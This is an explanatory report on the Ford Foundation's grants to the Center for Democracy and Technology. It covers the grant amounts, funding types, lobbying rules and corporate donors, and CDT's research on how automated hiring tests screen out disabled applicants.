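# Ford Foundation Grants to the Center for Democracy and Technology and Its AI Policy Work

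## The Ford Foundation, CDT and how foundations fund policy work

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) is a nonprofit in Washington that works on technology policy, including privacy, free expression, government surveillance and artificial intelligence. The Ford Foundation, a private grantmaker in New York, has funded it since at least 2010, at first with about $150,000 a year and later with multimillion-dollar awards. Most of the money was general support, which CDT may spend on any part of its charitable work. One grant paid only for work on algorithmic bias and disability.

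This mix makes it hard to say what Ford's money paid for. Anyone can connect a grant for a named report to that report, but a grant to the general budget goes into a pool with other donors' money and helps cover rent, salaries, research and letters to federal agencies.

### Ford's technology programme

Edsel Ford, the son of Henry Ford, started the Ford Foundation in 1936 with $25,000. The foundation has long been independent of the Ford Motor Company. It now has an $18 billion endowment and more than 2,300 grantees, according to *The $18 billion Ford Foundation is getting its biggest overhaul since 2015* (Lake, 2026).

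Ford's Technology and Society programme is the part of the foundation closest to CDT's field. Ford set out the programme's thinking in *U.S. and International Strategy*, and the same wording appears in *Technology & Society*, a two-page summary from February 2021. Ford argues that "technology is never neutral" and that its benefits and risks follow existing patterns of privilege and power, so new systems tend to deepen existing inequality. Its examples are social media companies that enabled discriminatory advertising for housing, jobs and credit, and biased algorithms that sent more police into communities of colour. Ford treats lack of internet access as part of the same problem, and says nearly 43 percent of people in the United States lack sufficient access at home. It concludes that governments should treat the internet as a public good and regulate it with enforceable rules that protect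 rights.

Ford therefore funds policy research, coordination and advocacy, and wants its grantees involved from the drafting of a policy through to its enforcement. Its aims include broadband access, net neutrality, limits on surveillance and the prevention of algorithmic bias. It also funds the growth of "public interest technology", a field of technically trained people who work for governments and nonprofits, because it thinks lawyers and policy experts run the regulatory system with too little technical help. Ford is open about having an agenda, and its own heading for the policy work is "Supporting progressive policy at every stage". It is much harder to know whether a given grantee adopted that agenda or already held it.

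The Ford Foundation put the programme's annual budget at $14 million, with a figure of $7 million for international work, and counted 118 grantees. It listed a further $38 million for 27 organisations under BUILD, a grant type that combines flexible funding with money for strengthening the organisation itself. (The BUILD figure probably covers several years, as BUILD grants do.)

In 2021 the Ford Foundation launched its first US programme on disability rights, funded at $10 million a year, after consulting about 200 disability leaders. It said that all its other programmes had begun to look at how their grantees could advance disability rights. A grant on disability and algorithms fits both Ford's interest in disability rights and its interest in technology.

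AI itself became a higher priority in 2023, when Ford and other foundations made a joint funding commitment in response to an announcement by Vice President Kamala Harris. The Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* put the total at more than $200 million, for work on reducing AI's harms and promoting its responsible use.

### CDT and its work on AI

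Jerry Berman, who had worked at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, founded CDT in 1994. Alexandra Reeve Givens became its president and chief executive in 2020. The Packard Foundation, which also funds CDT, describes it in the grant listing *Center for Democracy and Technology* as a nonpartisan organisation that advances civil rights and civil liberties in the digital age. Like Ford, Packard has given CDT money for general support rather than for a specific project, with grants of $750,000 in 2023 and $1.2 million in 2025.

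CDT's most visible AI team is the AI Governance Lab, which it set up in 2023. Biometric Update's *New public policy group forms to address AI risks* lists Ford among the lab's initial funders, with the Open Society Foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment. This links Ford to CDT's AI work more closely than general support alone would, though it does not show how much each funder gave. Miranda Bogen became the lab's founding director and Kevin Bankston its senior adviser. Both had worked at Meta. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in *How the leaders of CDT's new AI lab want to shape the policy conversation* that Bogen wanted to move the debate on regulation from high-level concepts to practical detail. Such detail includes how to audit a system and what a company should do about bias while building one.

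Other CDT teams work on AI too. CDT's civic technology work covers software that schools use to monitor pupils and that public agencies use to decide who gets benefits. Its work on disability and workers' rights covers tools such as automated hiring tests and employee-tracking software.

Much of this comes under algorithmic fairness, the study and prevention of unjustified differences in how automated systems treat groups of people. *Putting the Public Interest in Front of Technology*, a Stanford Social Innovation Review article that Ford sponsored, gives the example of algorithms that rate Black patients as needing less pain medication than white patients. If software recommended strong painkillers for 70 of 100 white patients but only 45 of 100 Black patients with the same injuries, and nothing medical explained the gap, the difference would be unjustified. The same numbers might be good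 medicine if the white patients had worse injuries.

Finding such a gap requires knowing which patients belong to which group, and many companies do not collect that information or are wary of holding it. The lab took up this problem in its first major report, a 120-page study of demographic measurement that CDT (2024) presented in its May newsletter.

### The types of grant

General support pays for an organisation and its work as a whole, while a project grant pays for the work it names. Nonprofit Brief's *Ford Foundation Sets a 50% Floor for Multiyear General Operating Support* (2026) points out that the length of a grant and the restrictions on it are separate decisions, so a nonprofit can have three years of project funding and still struggle to pay its finance staff, though project grants may cover some overheads.

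In Ford's records, core support lies between the two, because it is flexible but only within a named programme or project. For example, a core support grant to a lab inside a larger organisation could pay for any of the lab's work, but not for the organisation's other work.

The label "Social Bond" refers to where the money came from. In June 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Ford borrowed $1 billion by selling 30- and 50-year bonds. Foundations normally pay grants out of their endowments, but Ford wanted to give more at once without selling investments. A Social Bond grant may be general support or limited to a narrower purpose, so the label does not show what the recipient could spend it on.

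Some money also reaches nonprofits through pooled funds, in which several foundations combine their money and make grants jointly. Humanity AI, a collaboration that includes Ford, has announced more than $18 million in such grants, including awards to 12 organisations. Outsiders can see how much the fund gave each recipient but cannot work out how much of that came from Ford.

### BUILD and its evaluation

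BUILD stands for Building Institutions and Networks. In 2015, Ford committed $1 billion to it over five years, and in 2021 it committed another $1 billion, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *$2 Billion Later, Ford Scraps Its Institution-Building Program* (2025). The standard grant ran for five years, and its budget had two lines, general support and institutional strengthening. Devex's *What Ford's $2B trust-based initiative can teach fundraisers today* reported that some grantees struggled at first with this flexibility after years of itemised project budgets. Ford also offered technical help and brought grantees together to share their experiences.

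In February 2018 Ford hired NIRAS, a consulting firm, to run a developmental evaluation, which reports findings while a programme is still running so that its managers can adjust it. NIRAS began by meeting 47 grantees, 13 Ford programme officers and 8 Ford directors, then held a two-day workshop in New York (*Evaluation of BUILD Final Familiarization Report*, 2019). For the later phases, Philea (2023), an association of European foundations, lists grant documents, financial reports, case studies, a survey of all grantees and in-depth interviews, which the evaluators checked against one another. The evaluators chose contrasting case studies so that readers could compare organisations in the United States with others in the Global South, and organisations across different Ford programmes, according to NIRAS's *Final Report Annexes BUILD Developmental Evaluation* (2022).

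According to the Ford Foundation's summary, the main interim finding was that long commitment, flexible money and institutional strengthening together helped BUILD grantees advance their missions, and that no single part of the grant explained the effect. A second NIRAS study followed grantees over a longer period. Dwyer-Voss, Bisiaux and colleagues delivered its final report, *Longitudinal evaluation of BUILD*, in February 2025.

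The evaluation is decent evidence of how grantees used the money and what they thought of it, but weaker evidence of what would have happened without it. Ford chose the grantees and commissioned the evaluation, and the sources that Philea lists include no comparison with similar organisations outside BUILD. An organisation that Ford judged worth five years of funding might have grown stronger anyway. Grantees also had reason to speak well of flexible money, although checking their accounts against financial reports would have caught some of the exaggeration. The Ford Foundation says that a decade of grantmaking data shows its partners do their strongest work on multiyear flexible support. That seems plausible, but the evaluation's design cannot really separate the effect of the grant from the quality of the organisations that received it.

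### What the tax rules allow

US tax law treats Ford and CDT differently. Ford is a private foundation, typically funded by an endowment, while CDT is a public charity, which draws on many donors. Section 4945 of the Internal Revenue Code imposes a 20 percent tax on a private foundation's spending to influence legislation, and a further 100 percent tax if the foundation fails to correct the spending. A public charity may lobby as long as lobbying is not a substantial part of its activities.

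"Substantial" is vague, so section 501(h) lets public charities choose a numerical test instead. A charity that chooses it may spend on lobbying up to 20 percent of its first $500,000 of charitable spending, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the remainder, up to a maximum of $1 million. For a charity that spends $10 million a year, the limit is $100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $425,000 = $650,000.

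The foundation can give money to the charity without breaking either rule. Treasury regulations under section 4945 allow a private foundation to give general support to a public charity that lobbies, as long as it does not earmark the grant for lobbying. Even an oral understanding counts as earmarking. The foundation can also safely fund a specific project that includes some lobbying if it gives no more than the non-lobbying part of the project's budget. Ford states in a notice at the front of the report by Dwyer-Voss and colleagues that it does not lobby but may fund groups engaged in policy advocacy, including through general support not earmarked for lobbying.

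Lobbying also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. A communication is direct lobbying if it is addressed to a legislator, a legislator's staff or another official involved in legislation, and if it refers to specific legislation and takes a position on it. Urging the public to contact legislators about a bill also counts as lobbying. Under the Treasury regulations, "legislation" means action by bodies such as Congress, a state legislature or a city council, or by voters in a referendum. It does not include rules and guidance issued by executive agencies. A public comment, which is a written submission to an agency on a draft rule, draft guidance or request for information, therefore does not generally count as lobbying, even if it takes a strong position. It would count if its main purpose were to get the agency's help in passing or defeating a bill.

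Suppose a foundation gives $1 million in general support to the $10 million charity above. The charity spends $50,000 of it on urging senators to vote for a bill on hiring software, $150,000 on a comment to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission about draft guidance on the same subject, and $300,000 on a research report about how such software treats disabled applicants. The rest goes on salaries and rent. Only the $50,000 is lobbying. It counts towards the charity's $650,000 limit, and the foundation owes no tax. If the foundation had earmarked that $50,000 for the campaign, it would owe $10,000 in tax. The research report may support the bill and still not count as lobbying, if it sets out the facts fully enough for readers to judge for themselves, circulates beyond one side of the debate and does not tell anyone to contact a legislator.

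As a result, a charity can do a lot of policy work and still report little lobbying spending on its tax return. A group that spends its year writing comments to agencies, for example, may report almost none.

### Ford since November 2025

Heather Gerken, formerly dean of Yale Law School, became Ford's president in November 2025. Ford had just ended BUILD, partly to leave the new president free to set priorities, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Devex's *The Ford Foundation's BUILD initiative is over, but its influence isn't* reports that a spokesperson confirmed Ford would still pay the remaining $130 million it had promised through 2026.

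The larger change came on October 22, 2026, when Ford announced a strategy built around democracy. Its grants will go through seven areas: racial justice, gender equality, safety and justice, cooperation between countries, inclusive economies, "information as a public good", and democratic governance together with the rule of law. None has technology in its name. Information as a public good looks like the closest fit for CDT, but much of CDT's AI work is about hiring, benefits and schools. That area concerns the information and media environment, according to the description Luttig (2026) takes from the announcement in *The Ford Foundation and Its President Heather Gerken Answer America's Call*. Civil rights and civil liberties appear under democratic governance, so CDT could plausibly fit there as well.

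Ford will publish the details of each area during 2027. Pollard (2026), in *The Ford Foundation, one of the world's largest grantmakers*, reported for the Associated Press that from January Ford's staff will work in three temporary units, which will manage existing grants while moving new ones to the new plan. Some programmes will close, but Nick Turner, Ford's executive vice president for programmes, said it was "too early to say" which grantees would lose funding. Ford has not announced what will happen to Technology and Society.

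The Ford Foundation has been more definite about the form of its grants. In November 2026 it promised that at least half of its annual programme grantmaking would be general support lasting three to five years, and that from 2028 it would spend 5 percent of its programme budget on institutional strengthening. CDT already receives most of its Ford money as general support of that length.

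## Grant records: amounts, dates and purposes

The Ford Foundation's public database, which has a page for each of its grants, lists at least nine grants to CDT. Those nine total $9,570,207. More than nine-tenths of that money comes from grants that Ford approved in 2019 or later.

| Approved | Term | Type | Amount | Average per year | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | April 2010 – March 2012 | Regular | $100,000 | $50,000 | Legal basis for net neutrality rules |
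| July 2012 | July 2012 – March 2014 | Regular | $250,000 | $143,000 | Global network of internet policy advocates |
| July 2014 | July 2014 – June 2015 | Regular | $150,000 | $150,000 | Core support for a consumer privacy project |
| June 2015 | July 2015 – June 2016 | Regular | $150,000 | $150,000 | General support (surveillance, open internet) |
| July 2018 | July 2018 – June 2019 | Regular | $150,000 | $150,000 | General support (surveillance, open internet) |
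| April 2019 | July 2019 – June 2021 | Regular | $366,000 | $183,000 | General support (digital rights, inequality) |
| September 2020 | May 2020 – June 2021 | Regular | $554,207 | $475,000 | Core support for a project on algorithmic bias and disability |
| July 2021 | July 2021 – June 2026 | Social Bond | $3,250,000 | $650,000 | General support, plus core support for a programme on algorithmic fairness and disability |
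| June 2024 | February 2024 – January 2028 | BUILD | $4,600,000 | $1,150,000 | General support, plus institutional strengthening |

The yearly average is the award divided by the length of its term.

The Ford Foundation's first three grants to CDT paid for specific work. The first, *To work with media grantees to develop a stable legal foundation*, was about net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Under the second, *To develop a global network of Internet policy advocates*, CDT also explained negotiations over a telecommunications treaty to civil society groups. The third was *Core support for the Consumer Privacy project*.

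The Ford Foundation began giving general support in 2015 with a $150,000 grant, *General support to protect against intrusive government and corporate surveillance*. It gave the same amount in 2018, with the same description. The 2019 grant, *General support to preserve and develop principles to protect the digital rights*, started at $300,000, and Ford added $66,000 in July 2020. The 2019 grant's description mentions inequality that technology makes worse, which is closer to the thinking of Ford's Technology and Society programme.

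### How much of the money was for AI

Only one of Ford's grants to CDT was entirely for AI work. The Ford Foundation's *Core support to the Algorithmic Bias and Disability Rights Project* gave CDT $554,207 over 14 months to bring disability rights advocates together with people working on algorithmic fairness. CDT's 2020 annual report, *Bridging the Divide* (2021), also credits Ford's support for a new focus on how algorithms affect disabled people.

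The grant's term began in May 2020, the month Alexandra Reeve Givens became CDT's president. Givens was also vice chair of the Christopher & Dana Reeve Foundation, a charity for people with paralysis, so the idea may well have come from CDT rather than Ford. Neither organisation's record shows who proposed it.

The 2021 grant is harder to classify because it covers two purposes. The Ford Foundation's *General support to promote democratic values and individual rights* also includes core support for an Algorithmic Fairness and Disability Rights Program, and the amount is not divided between them. Ford's 2019 and 2020 grants both ended in June 2021, and the new grant began the next month. The old grants averaged about $183,000 a year for general support and $475,000 a year for the disability project, or $658,000 together, while the new one averages $650,000. Ford seems to have combined the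 two grants and kept the yearly amount about the same, though the match could be a coincidence. If Ford did combine them, the program's share would be roughly $2.4 million over five years.

If the guess is right, Ford's support grew less suddenly in 2021 than it appears from the headline figure. The yearly amount had already risen in 2020, when Ford added the disability project. The main change in 2021 was that Ford moved from one- and two-year grants to a five-year one.

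The description of the 2024 grant opens with the same phrase about democratic values and individual rights, then adds disability rights, "other issues of technology and justice" and institutional strengthening. It names no AI project, but the Ford Foundation does mention AI in some grants. For example, *Core support to the Data Policy program*, a $325,000 award to the Movement Advancement Project in October 2025, is for expertise on "privacy, AI and data governance". Ford therefore probably did not set aside any of CDT's 2024 grant for AI, though CDT remained free to spend the money on it.

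Ford was among the initial funders of CDT's AI Governance Lab in 2023, but none of the nine grants in the table mentions the lab, and only the 2021 grant was running that year. CDT may have paid for part of the lab out of Ford's general support. Ford may also have made a separate grant missing from the table, or promised money that it didn't formally approve until 2024.

Ford therefore demonstrably earmarked $554,207 for AI, about 6 percent of the total. Adding the whole 2021 grant would give $3.8 million, or 40 percent, which is certainly too high because part of that grant was general support. The guess above gives about $2.9 million, or 31 percent. CDT's accounts do not narrow the range. Its *Financial Statements for the Year Ended December 31, 2021* (2022) divide programme spending among seven headings, such as "Privacy and Data" and "Free Expression", and none of them is AI or disability.

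### Averages, payments and booked revenue

The four grants that Ford approved from 2019 to 2024 total $8,770,207. The two largest overlapped from February 2024 to June 2026, when Ford's support averaged $1.8 million a year. That is about 17 percent of CDT's 2024 US income of $10,535,921, an unaudited figure from the *Financials* page that CDT updated in July 2025. Since July 2026 only the newer grant has been running, and its $1.15 million a year is about 11 percent of the 2024 figure.

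These percentages give a sense of scale, but the $1.8 million figure for 2024 is an average, which spreads an award evenly over its term. Ford may not have paid CDT that amount in 2024, because its instalments need not be equal. CDT may not have recorded that amount as income either, because under US accounting rules it books an award as revenue once the donor has notified it and it has met any conditions, even if some of the money will arrive years later.

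These measures differ widely for the 2021 grant. CDT's grant income rose from $2.0 million in 2020 to $5.5 million in 2021, while its spending stayed at $6.4 million. CDT's accounts do not name donors, but CDT reported in them that it had no conditional awards left to book at the end of 2021. It had therefore almost certainly booked all $3.25 million of Ford's grant by then. Averaged over its term, the grant comes to $325,000 for the six months to the end of 2021.

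At the end of 2021, donors of all kinds still owed CDT about $2.0 million for 2022 and $500,000 a year from 2023 to 2025. Even if Ford owed all $1.5 million due after 2022, it must have paid, or been due to pay, at least $1.75 million by the end of 2022. Spreading the grant evenly would have given CDT only $975,000 by then.

CDT's accounting for the 2024 grant is less clear. If CDT recorded all $4.6 million that year, Ford would account for 79 percent of its foundation income, leaving about $1.2 million from all other foundations combined. CDT lists the Knight Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative as giving at least $500,000 each in 2024, and several more foundations as giving $100,000 or more. Those amounts would not fit within that $1.2 million unless CDT's donor list counts cash payments on awards it booked in earlier years.

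CDT's tax returns show the same unevenness over a longer period. ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer, a database of nonprofit filings, lists CDT's revenue as $11.3 million in 2022, $7.8 million in 2023 and $11.3 million in 2024. CDT's own page gives a lower figure for 2024, published before the audit. Spending rose much more steadily, from $6.9 million to $7.3 million to $8.8 million, so it is probably a better basis for comparison than revenue. Ford's $1.8 million average is about a fifth of CDT's 2024 spending.

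CDT reports multi-year general support as money "with donor restrictions" until the years it is meant for, so a large restricted balance does not mean that donors chose the projects. Of the $5.0 million in restricted funds that CDT held at the end of 2021, $2.9 million was restricted only by time.

### Gaps in the grant list

No grant in the table covers July 2016 to June 2018, but Ford seems to have funded CDT in that period. CDT's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) lists Ford among donors of $100,000 or more, the tier below $200,000 or more. This could be a late payment on the 2015 grant, but a renewal missing from the table seems more likely, since the 2015 and 2018 grants have the same size and purpose. If Ford renewed at the same rate for both years, its true total would be $300,000 higher.

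The Ford Foundation's tax returns for 2016 and 2017 should list any payments to CDT in those years, with their purposes and amounts. Its *2019 Form 990-PF*, the annual return that private foundations file, gives these details for each grant paid during the year. A payment may be only one instalment of a larger award.

No direct Ford grant to CDT after June 2024 has been found, though the database includes awards from as late as October 2025. A new grant would not be expected so soon, because the 2024 grant runs until January 2028. But the 2021 grant ended in June 2026, and the database lists no separate successor for the algorithmic fairness programme. CDT may be paying for that work out of the 2024 grant, whose description mentions disability rights.

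### Humanity AI and other foundations

CDT received another $500,000 in 2026 from Humanity AI, the pooled fund that Ford contributes to. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* gives the purpose as advancing civil rights and civil liberties through "advocacy, legislative, and regulatory engagement". Nine other organisations, including the AI Now Institute and the Partnership on AI, received the same amount.

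This money does not belong in Ford's total, because the announcement does not show how much each of the fund's ten founding partners contributed. There is no reason to assume an equal split, which would make Ford's share of the CDT grant $50,000. Counting the full $500,000 for Ford would also risk double counting, because three other partners (the MacArthur and Packard foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment) fund CDT directly.

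The MacArthur Foundation has made two small grants to CDT specifically for AI work: $40,000 in 2022 for research on how the federal government buys AI, and $50,000 in 2025 for educational materials for policymakers. Its larger, flexible awards include a three-year grant of $600,000 in 2023 and a three-year grant of $900,000 in 2026. The 2026 grant is for general operations as CDT "continues to advance its work on artificial intelligence". MacArthur's grants to CDT since 2010 total about $2.7 million, less than a third of Ford's.

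The Packard Foundation's support is also smaller than Ford's. Its two general support grants average about $250,000 a year over 36 months and $380,000 a year over 38 months. The Knight Foundation paid for CDT's in-house research team, which began with work on disinformation. CDT's foundation donors are politically mixed and include the Charles Koch Institute, part of the libertarian Koch network, which gave at least $100,000 in both 2017 and 2020.

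Foundations' share of CDT's income has grown substantially over the period of Ford's larger grants, according to figures CDT published for three years.

| Source of income | 2017 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations | 26% | 48% | 56% |
| Corporations | 35% | 39% | 24% |
| Events | 17% | 11% | 10% |
| Court settlements and other | 17% | 1% | 7% |
| Individuals | 5% | 2% | 3% |

Corporate funding has not fallen in dollars. Applying the percentages to CDT's total revenue gives roughly $2.2 million from corporations in 2017, $2.3 million in 2020 and $2.5 million in 2024. Foundation income rose from about $1.6 million to $5.8 million.

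### Company money and independence

CDT also receives money from technology companies that have a stake in the rules it tries to shape. In 2024, Google and Meta each gave at least $500,000, which put them in its top tier of donors alongside Ford. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft each gave at least $100,000. Among the companies best known for AI models, OpenAI gave at least $50,000, and Anthropic and Cohere gave at least $10,000 each.

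The corporate share in the table probably understates corporate support, because most of the events income comes from Tech Prom, CDT's annual dinner. Its top sponsors in 2020 were Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, Intel, Microsoft and the law firm Mayer Brown. Corporations and events together supplied 34 percent of CDT's income in 2024, down from about half in 2017 and 2020.

Critics see a conflict of interest. InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, lists Amazon, Google and Facebook among CDT's largest donors in its profile *Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT)*. Even if no company asks for a favour, staff who know that a donor decides each year whether to give again might choose gentler wording or a different subject.

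Company staff have also held formal roles at CDT. In 2020 its board included Julie Brill of Microsoft, and its advisory council included people from Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft. CDT said it listed board members' employers only to identify them. Brill was the board's treasurer until October 2024.

CDT says its donors have "no influence or control" over its projects, priorities or publications. Its donation page, *Our Work Has Never Been More Important*, adds that donors have no role in decisions about policy or the oversight of companies. CDT also publishes its donors' names, grouped by size of gift, which US law does not require public charities to do.

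CDT's claim about priorities is too strong if taken literally, because Ford helped make algorithms and disability a priority by funding a project on the subject, even if it had no say in the findings. In 2021 CDT used about $1.5 million that donors had restricted to particular programmes, equal to 23 percent of its spending that year. It would be more defensible for CDT to claim that donors can choose what to fund but cannot dictate the conclusions.

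There is some evidence for that version. In 2017 CDT fought the repeal of net neutrality and broadband privacy rules, even though the rules restrained two of its donors, Verizon and AT&T. This is a fairly easy test, because those two gave much less than Google, Facebook and Amazon, and the rules applied to internet providers. Facebook, which gave at least $200,000 in 2017, is a harder test. CDT says it was among the first to warn that Facebook's "ethnic affinity" advertising tool could enable unlawful discrimination, and it then worked directly with the company on changes. A supporter could call that effective pressure on a donor, while a critic could call it softer than complaining to a regulator. CDT did file such a complaint in 2017 against Hotspot Shield, a privacy app whose maker is not on its list of major donors.

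CDT could also withstand losing any one company's donations more easily than before. Its net assets grew from $2.1 million at the end of 2018 to $16.0 million at the end of 2024. That was enough to cover nearly two years of spending, though donors had reserved some of it for particular purposes or later years. Ford's long grants probably helped by providing income that did not depend on companies renewing their gifts. But losing all corporate donations at once would still cut CDT's income by $2.5 million a year, more than Ford's average annual giving at its peak.

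None of these records shows a company changing or stopping a CDT report. They probably would not show it even if it had happened, because accounts and donor lists do not include drafts, emails or abandoned projects.

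## The research on algorithmic bias and disability

In December 2021, CDT and the American Association of People with Disabilities (AAPD), a national disability rights group, published the report *Centering Disability in Technology Policy*. They asked how technology groups could take disabled people into account and where disability groups could join debates about technology. Both groups drew on conversations with 20 leaders in the two fields, according to Digital Watch's *CDT and AAPD Report*, and Freedman Consulting helped. NetGain Partnership's *Disability Justice in Technology Policy* (2022), a page for a funders' event about the report, credits Ford's "leadership on this issue and support for the report".

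The subjects included internet access, jobs, privacy, policing and the monitoring of students, according to Inside Philanthropy's *For This New Fund, "There Is No Technology Justice Without Disability Justice"*. One concern was that tenant-screening software makes it easier for landlords to turn disabled people away. AAPD's president, Maria Town, called for disability and technology groups to build expertise together in the group's press release, *Centering Disability in Technology Policy* (2021). Twenty conversations are a reasonable way to set an agenda, but they can't show how often tenant-screening software rejects disabled applicants.

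### Hiring tests and screen-out

CDT had already published more specific work on hiring. *Algorithm-driven Hiring Tools* (2020) examines whether such tools violate the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), the main US law against disability discrimination. It analyses the law and what at least nine vendors said about their products, but does not test the products.

They cited other researchers' figures that 76 percent of companies with more than 100 employees used personality tests and about 33 percent of businesses used some form of AI in hiring or other personnel work. One vendor's face-analysis tool had processed more than a million applicants.

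Vendors usually build these tools by testing a company's current employees and looking for results that correlate with good performance, such as meeting sales targets. The software then scores applicants on how closely they resemble the successful employees. If few of those employees are disabled, the software has little information about how a disabled person might do the job well in a different way.

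The ADA requires private employers with 15 or more employees to make hiring tests accessible or offer a reasonable accommodation, such as a live interview instead of a recorded one, unless it would cause undue hardship. The law also restricts screen-out, which occurs when a qualified person is rejected by a test or criterion because of a disability. A criterion that screens out disabled people must be related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the employer must consider whether the applicant could do the job with a reasonable accommodation.

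Suppose a company hiring a bookkeeper uses an arithmetic game in which sums appear in bubbles and vanish after a few seconds. One applicant has low vision and has kept accounts for ten years with a screen magnifier and ordinary accounting software. She can't find the bubbles before they vanish, so she scores in the 3rd percentile and gets an automatic rejection.

The game has screened her out because of her disability. To defend using the game, the company would have to show that bookkeepers need to spot and solve sums within seconds, which is unlikely when software does the sums. Even if it could, it would still have to ask whether she could do the job with a magnifier, and her ten years of experience suggest that she could.

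In video tests, applicants also may not know what the software measures. CDT gives the example of an autistic applicant who has no reason to ask for an accommodation because nobody has told them that the software scores eye contact.

CDT recommended that employers test only the skills a job requires, explain their tests in advance and offer alternatives. It also suggested sending some applicants through a traditional hiring process at random, so that choosing the alternative would not identify someone as disabled. It called for investigations and updated guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the ADA in employment. CDT took the findings to a California civil rights regulator the following April (CDT, 2021).

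Legal analysis of this kind can show that a practice is probably unlawful if the tool works as the vendor describes, but not how many people the tool has wrongly rejected or whether a court would agree.

### Why a comparison between groups can miss it

Many vendors check their tests for bias with the four-fifths rule. A test fails if its selection rate for a protected group is less than 80 percent of its rate for the majority group. CDT argued that the rule works badly for disability.

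Say 1,000 people apply for a job, 100 of them disabled. Half of the 900 non-disabled applicants pass the test. Of the disabled applicants, 90 have conditions that don't affect their scores, and half of them pass too. The other ten have low vision, and all ten fail. The pass rate is 45 percent for disabled applicants and 50 percent for everyone else. Since 45 is 90 percent of 50, the test satisfies the four-fifths rule even though every applicant with low vision failed.

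An auditor who looked separately at the ten people with low vision would notice that all of them failed, which at a 50 percent pass rate would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times. But employers often don't know who has low vision. If only two of the ten had disclosed it, the auditor would see two failures out of two, which would happen by chance a quarter of the time.

Passing the audit would not protect the employer either. Brookings' *The EEOC wants to make AI hiring fairer for people with disabilities* explains that discrimination against one disabled person violates the ADA even if the group statistics look fair.

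The missing data is the subject of another CDT report. Aboulafia, Bogen and Swenor (2024), in *To Reduce Disability Bias in Technology, Start With Disability Data*, reviewed existing research to find out why datasets leave disabled people out or describe them wrongly. Some surveys never ask about disability, and others miss people in group homes and prisons or use forms that don't work with screen readers, the software that reads a screen aloud. Stigma also discourages disclosure. In one survey they cite, 64 percent of adults had a health condition or impairment, but only 12 percent identified as disabled. (Part of that gap is probably legitimate, since many health conditions are not disabilities.)

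The number of people counted as disabled also depends on how disability is defined. The Census Bureau proposed counting people as disabled only if they had "a lot of difficulty" with an activity or could not do it at all. Critics calculated that this would have cut the official number of disabled Americans by nearly 40 percent, and the bureau dropped the plan.

Aboulafia and colleagues made seven recommendations. The main one was to collect disability data wherever organisations already collect data on race, age or gender. They paired this with limits on how much data organisations collect, what they use it for and how long they keep it. They also recommended making forms accessible, improving definitions and involving disabled people in technology and policy. Finally, they advised using imperfect data while continuing to improve it.

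This is more hopeful about statistics than CDT was in 2020, when it told employers to rely on qualitative analysis instead of statistical audits. I don't think the two positions conflict much. More data would help with disabilities that are rare or undisclosed, but two people with the same diagnosis can still perform very differently on the same test.

### Seventeen people take the tests

In a later CDT study, *Screened Out*, Luria, Scherer and colleagues (2024) examined disabled applicants' experiences of digital hiring tests. They recruited 17 disabled people, of whom 11 sought or might seek hourly work and six were lawyers or law students. Between November 2023 and May 2024, participants attempted seven or eight tests each on test-preparation websites and then gave hour-long interviews.

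Nine of the 17 people could not complete at least one test because of a disability, and seven more scored below the 5th percentile on at least one. The worst results came from a timed arithmetic game like the one in the bookkeeper example. Seven people could not complete it, and nine of the ten who did scored below the 5th percentile. On a test of recognising emotions in photographs, the 15 people who finished averaged 31.2 out of 100.

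In the video interview, software labelled the facial expressions in 126 answers, nine from each of 14 people. It labelled only two answers as happy, both from the same person, and labelled that person's other seven as disgust. One participant had severe facial injuries from a shotgun blast and could not really smile or frown.

The interviews help explain the scores. Blind participants found that their screen readers could not interpret the tests, and one got through a game only by running text recognition on the screen and simulating mouse clicks. A lawyer with a brain injury scored in the 4th percentile on one game, despite taking depositions and arguing motions in court. Another participant said the experience felt like a test of "how disabled are you?"

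The study had only 17 participants, but nine in ten scored below the 5th percentile on the arithmetic game. If they had performed like the people the website compared them with, about one in 20 would have scored that low. The gap is far too large to be luck. However, the study had no non-disabled participants, and the website's comparison group may have included people who had practised. Tiredness may also have affected the scores, since each sitting could last two hours. The lack of non-disabled participants is a bigger problem for the video test, because plenty of non-disabled people look neutral when talking to a webcam.

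Luria and colleagues also could not confirm that the practice tests matched the ones employers use, or find out how employers use the scores. Their study is good evidence that these tests can block capable disabled people, but it can't show how often this happens to disabled applicants in general. It may understate the barriers, because some people dropped out when the tests became too difficult.

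They recommended that employers first ask whether a test is necessary, then try it with workers who have a wide range of disabilities. They also said that people should review the results, and that employers should use scores to supplement other information rather than to reject applicants. They described these steps as reducing harm, because they thought some barriers might be impossible to remove.

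### Objections from vendors and employers

Vendors argue that software can be fairer than human recruiters because it applies the same rules to everyone. CDT replied that the rules often come from data on existing employees, and that one widely sold product can repeat a mistake at many companies. Both could be right, because a tool might reduce the effect of a recruiter's racial prejudice and still reject people with low vision.

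According to Luria and colleagues, developers and employers also tend to oppose new regulation, often citing internal studies that found no added bias. Those studies are reassuring only if they used a method capable of detecting screen-out, which a four-fifths comparison often fails to detect.

Some vendors offer accommodations. In 2020 pymetrics, which sold game-based tests, offered settings for people with ADHD, dyslexia or colour blindness. CDT pointed out that these did not help people who could not play the games at all. Asking for an accommodation can also reveal a disability, even though US law generally bars employers from asking about disability before making a conditional job offer.

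Luria and colleagues cite a 2022 study which found that researchers had for decades substantially overestimated how well cognitive tests predict job performance. This weakens the argument an employer could make that the tests predict who will do well, but it doesn't show that they are useless.

Participants disagreed about whether better design would solve the problem. Some thought it could, but most believed the tests were biased in ways that design could not fix. A remote test taken at any hour suits some disabled people better than an office interview. Luria and colleagues acknowledged that researchers may need to repeat the study with more accessible tests to find out how much of the disadvantage comes from poor web design. I suspect developers could fix the screen reader failures fairly easily, but not a test that scores the expressions of someone who can't smile.

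### Benefits, surveillance and the 2025 report

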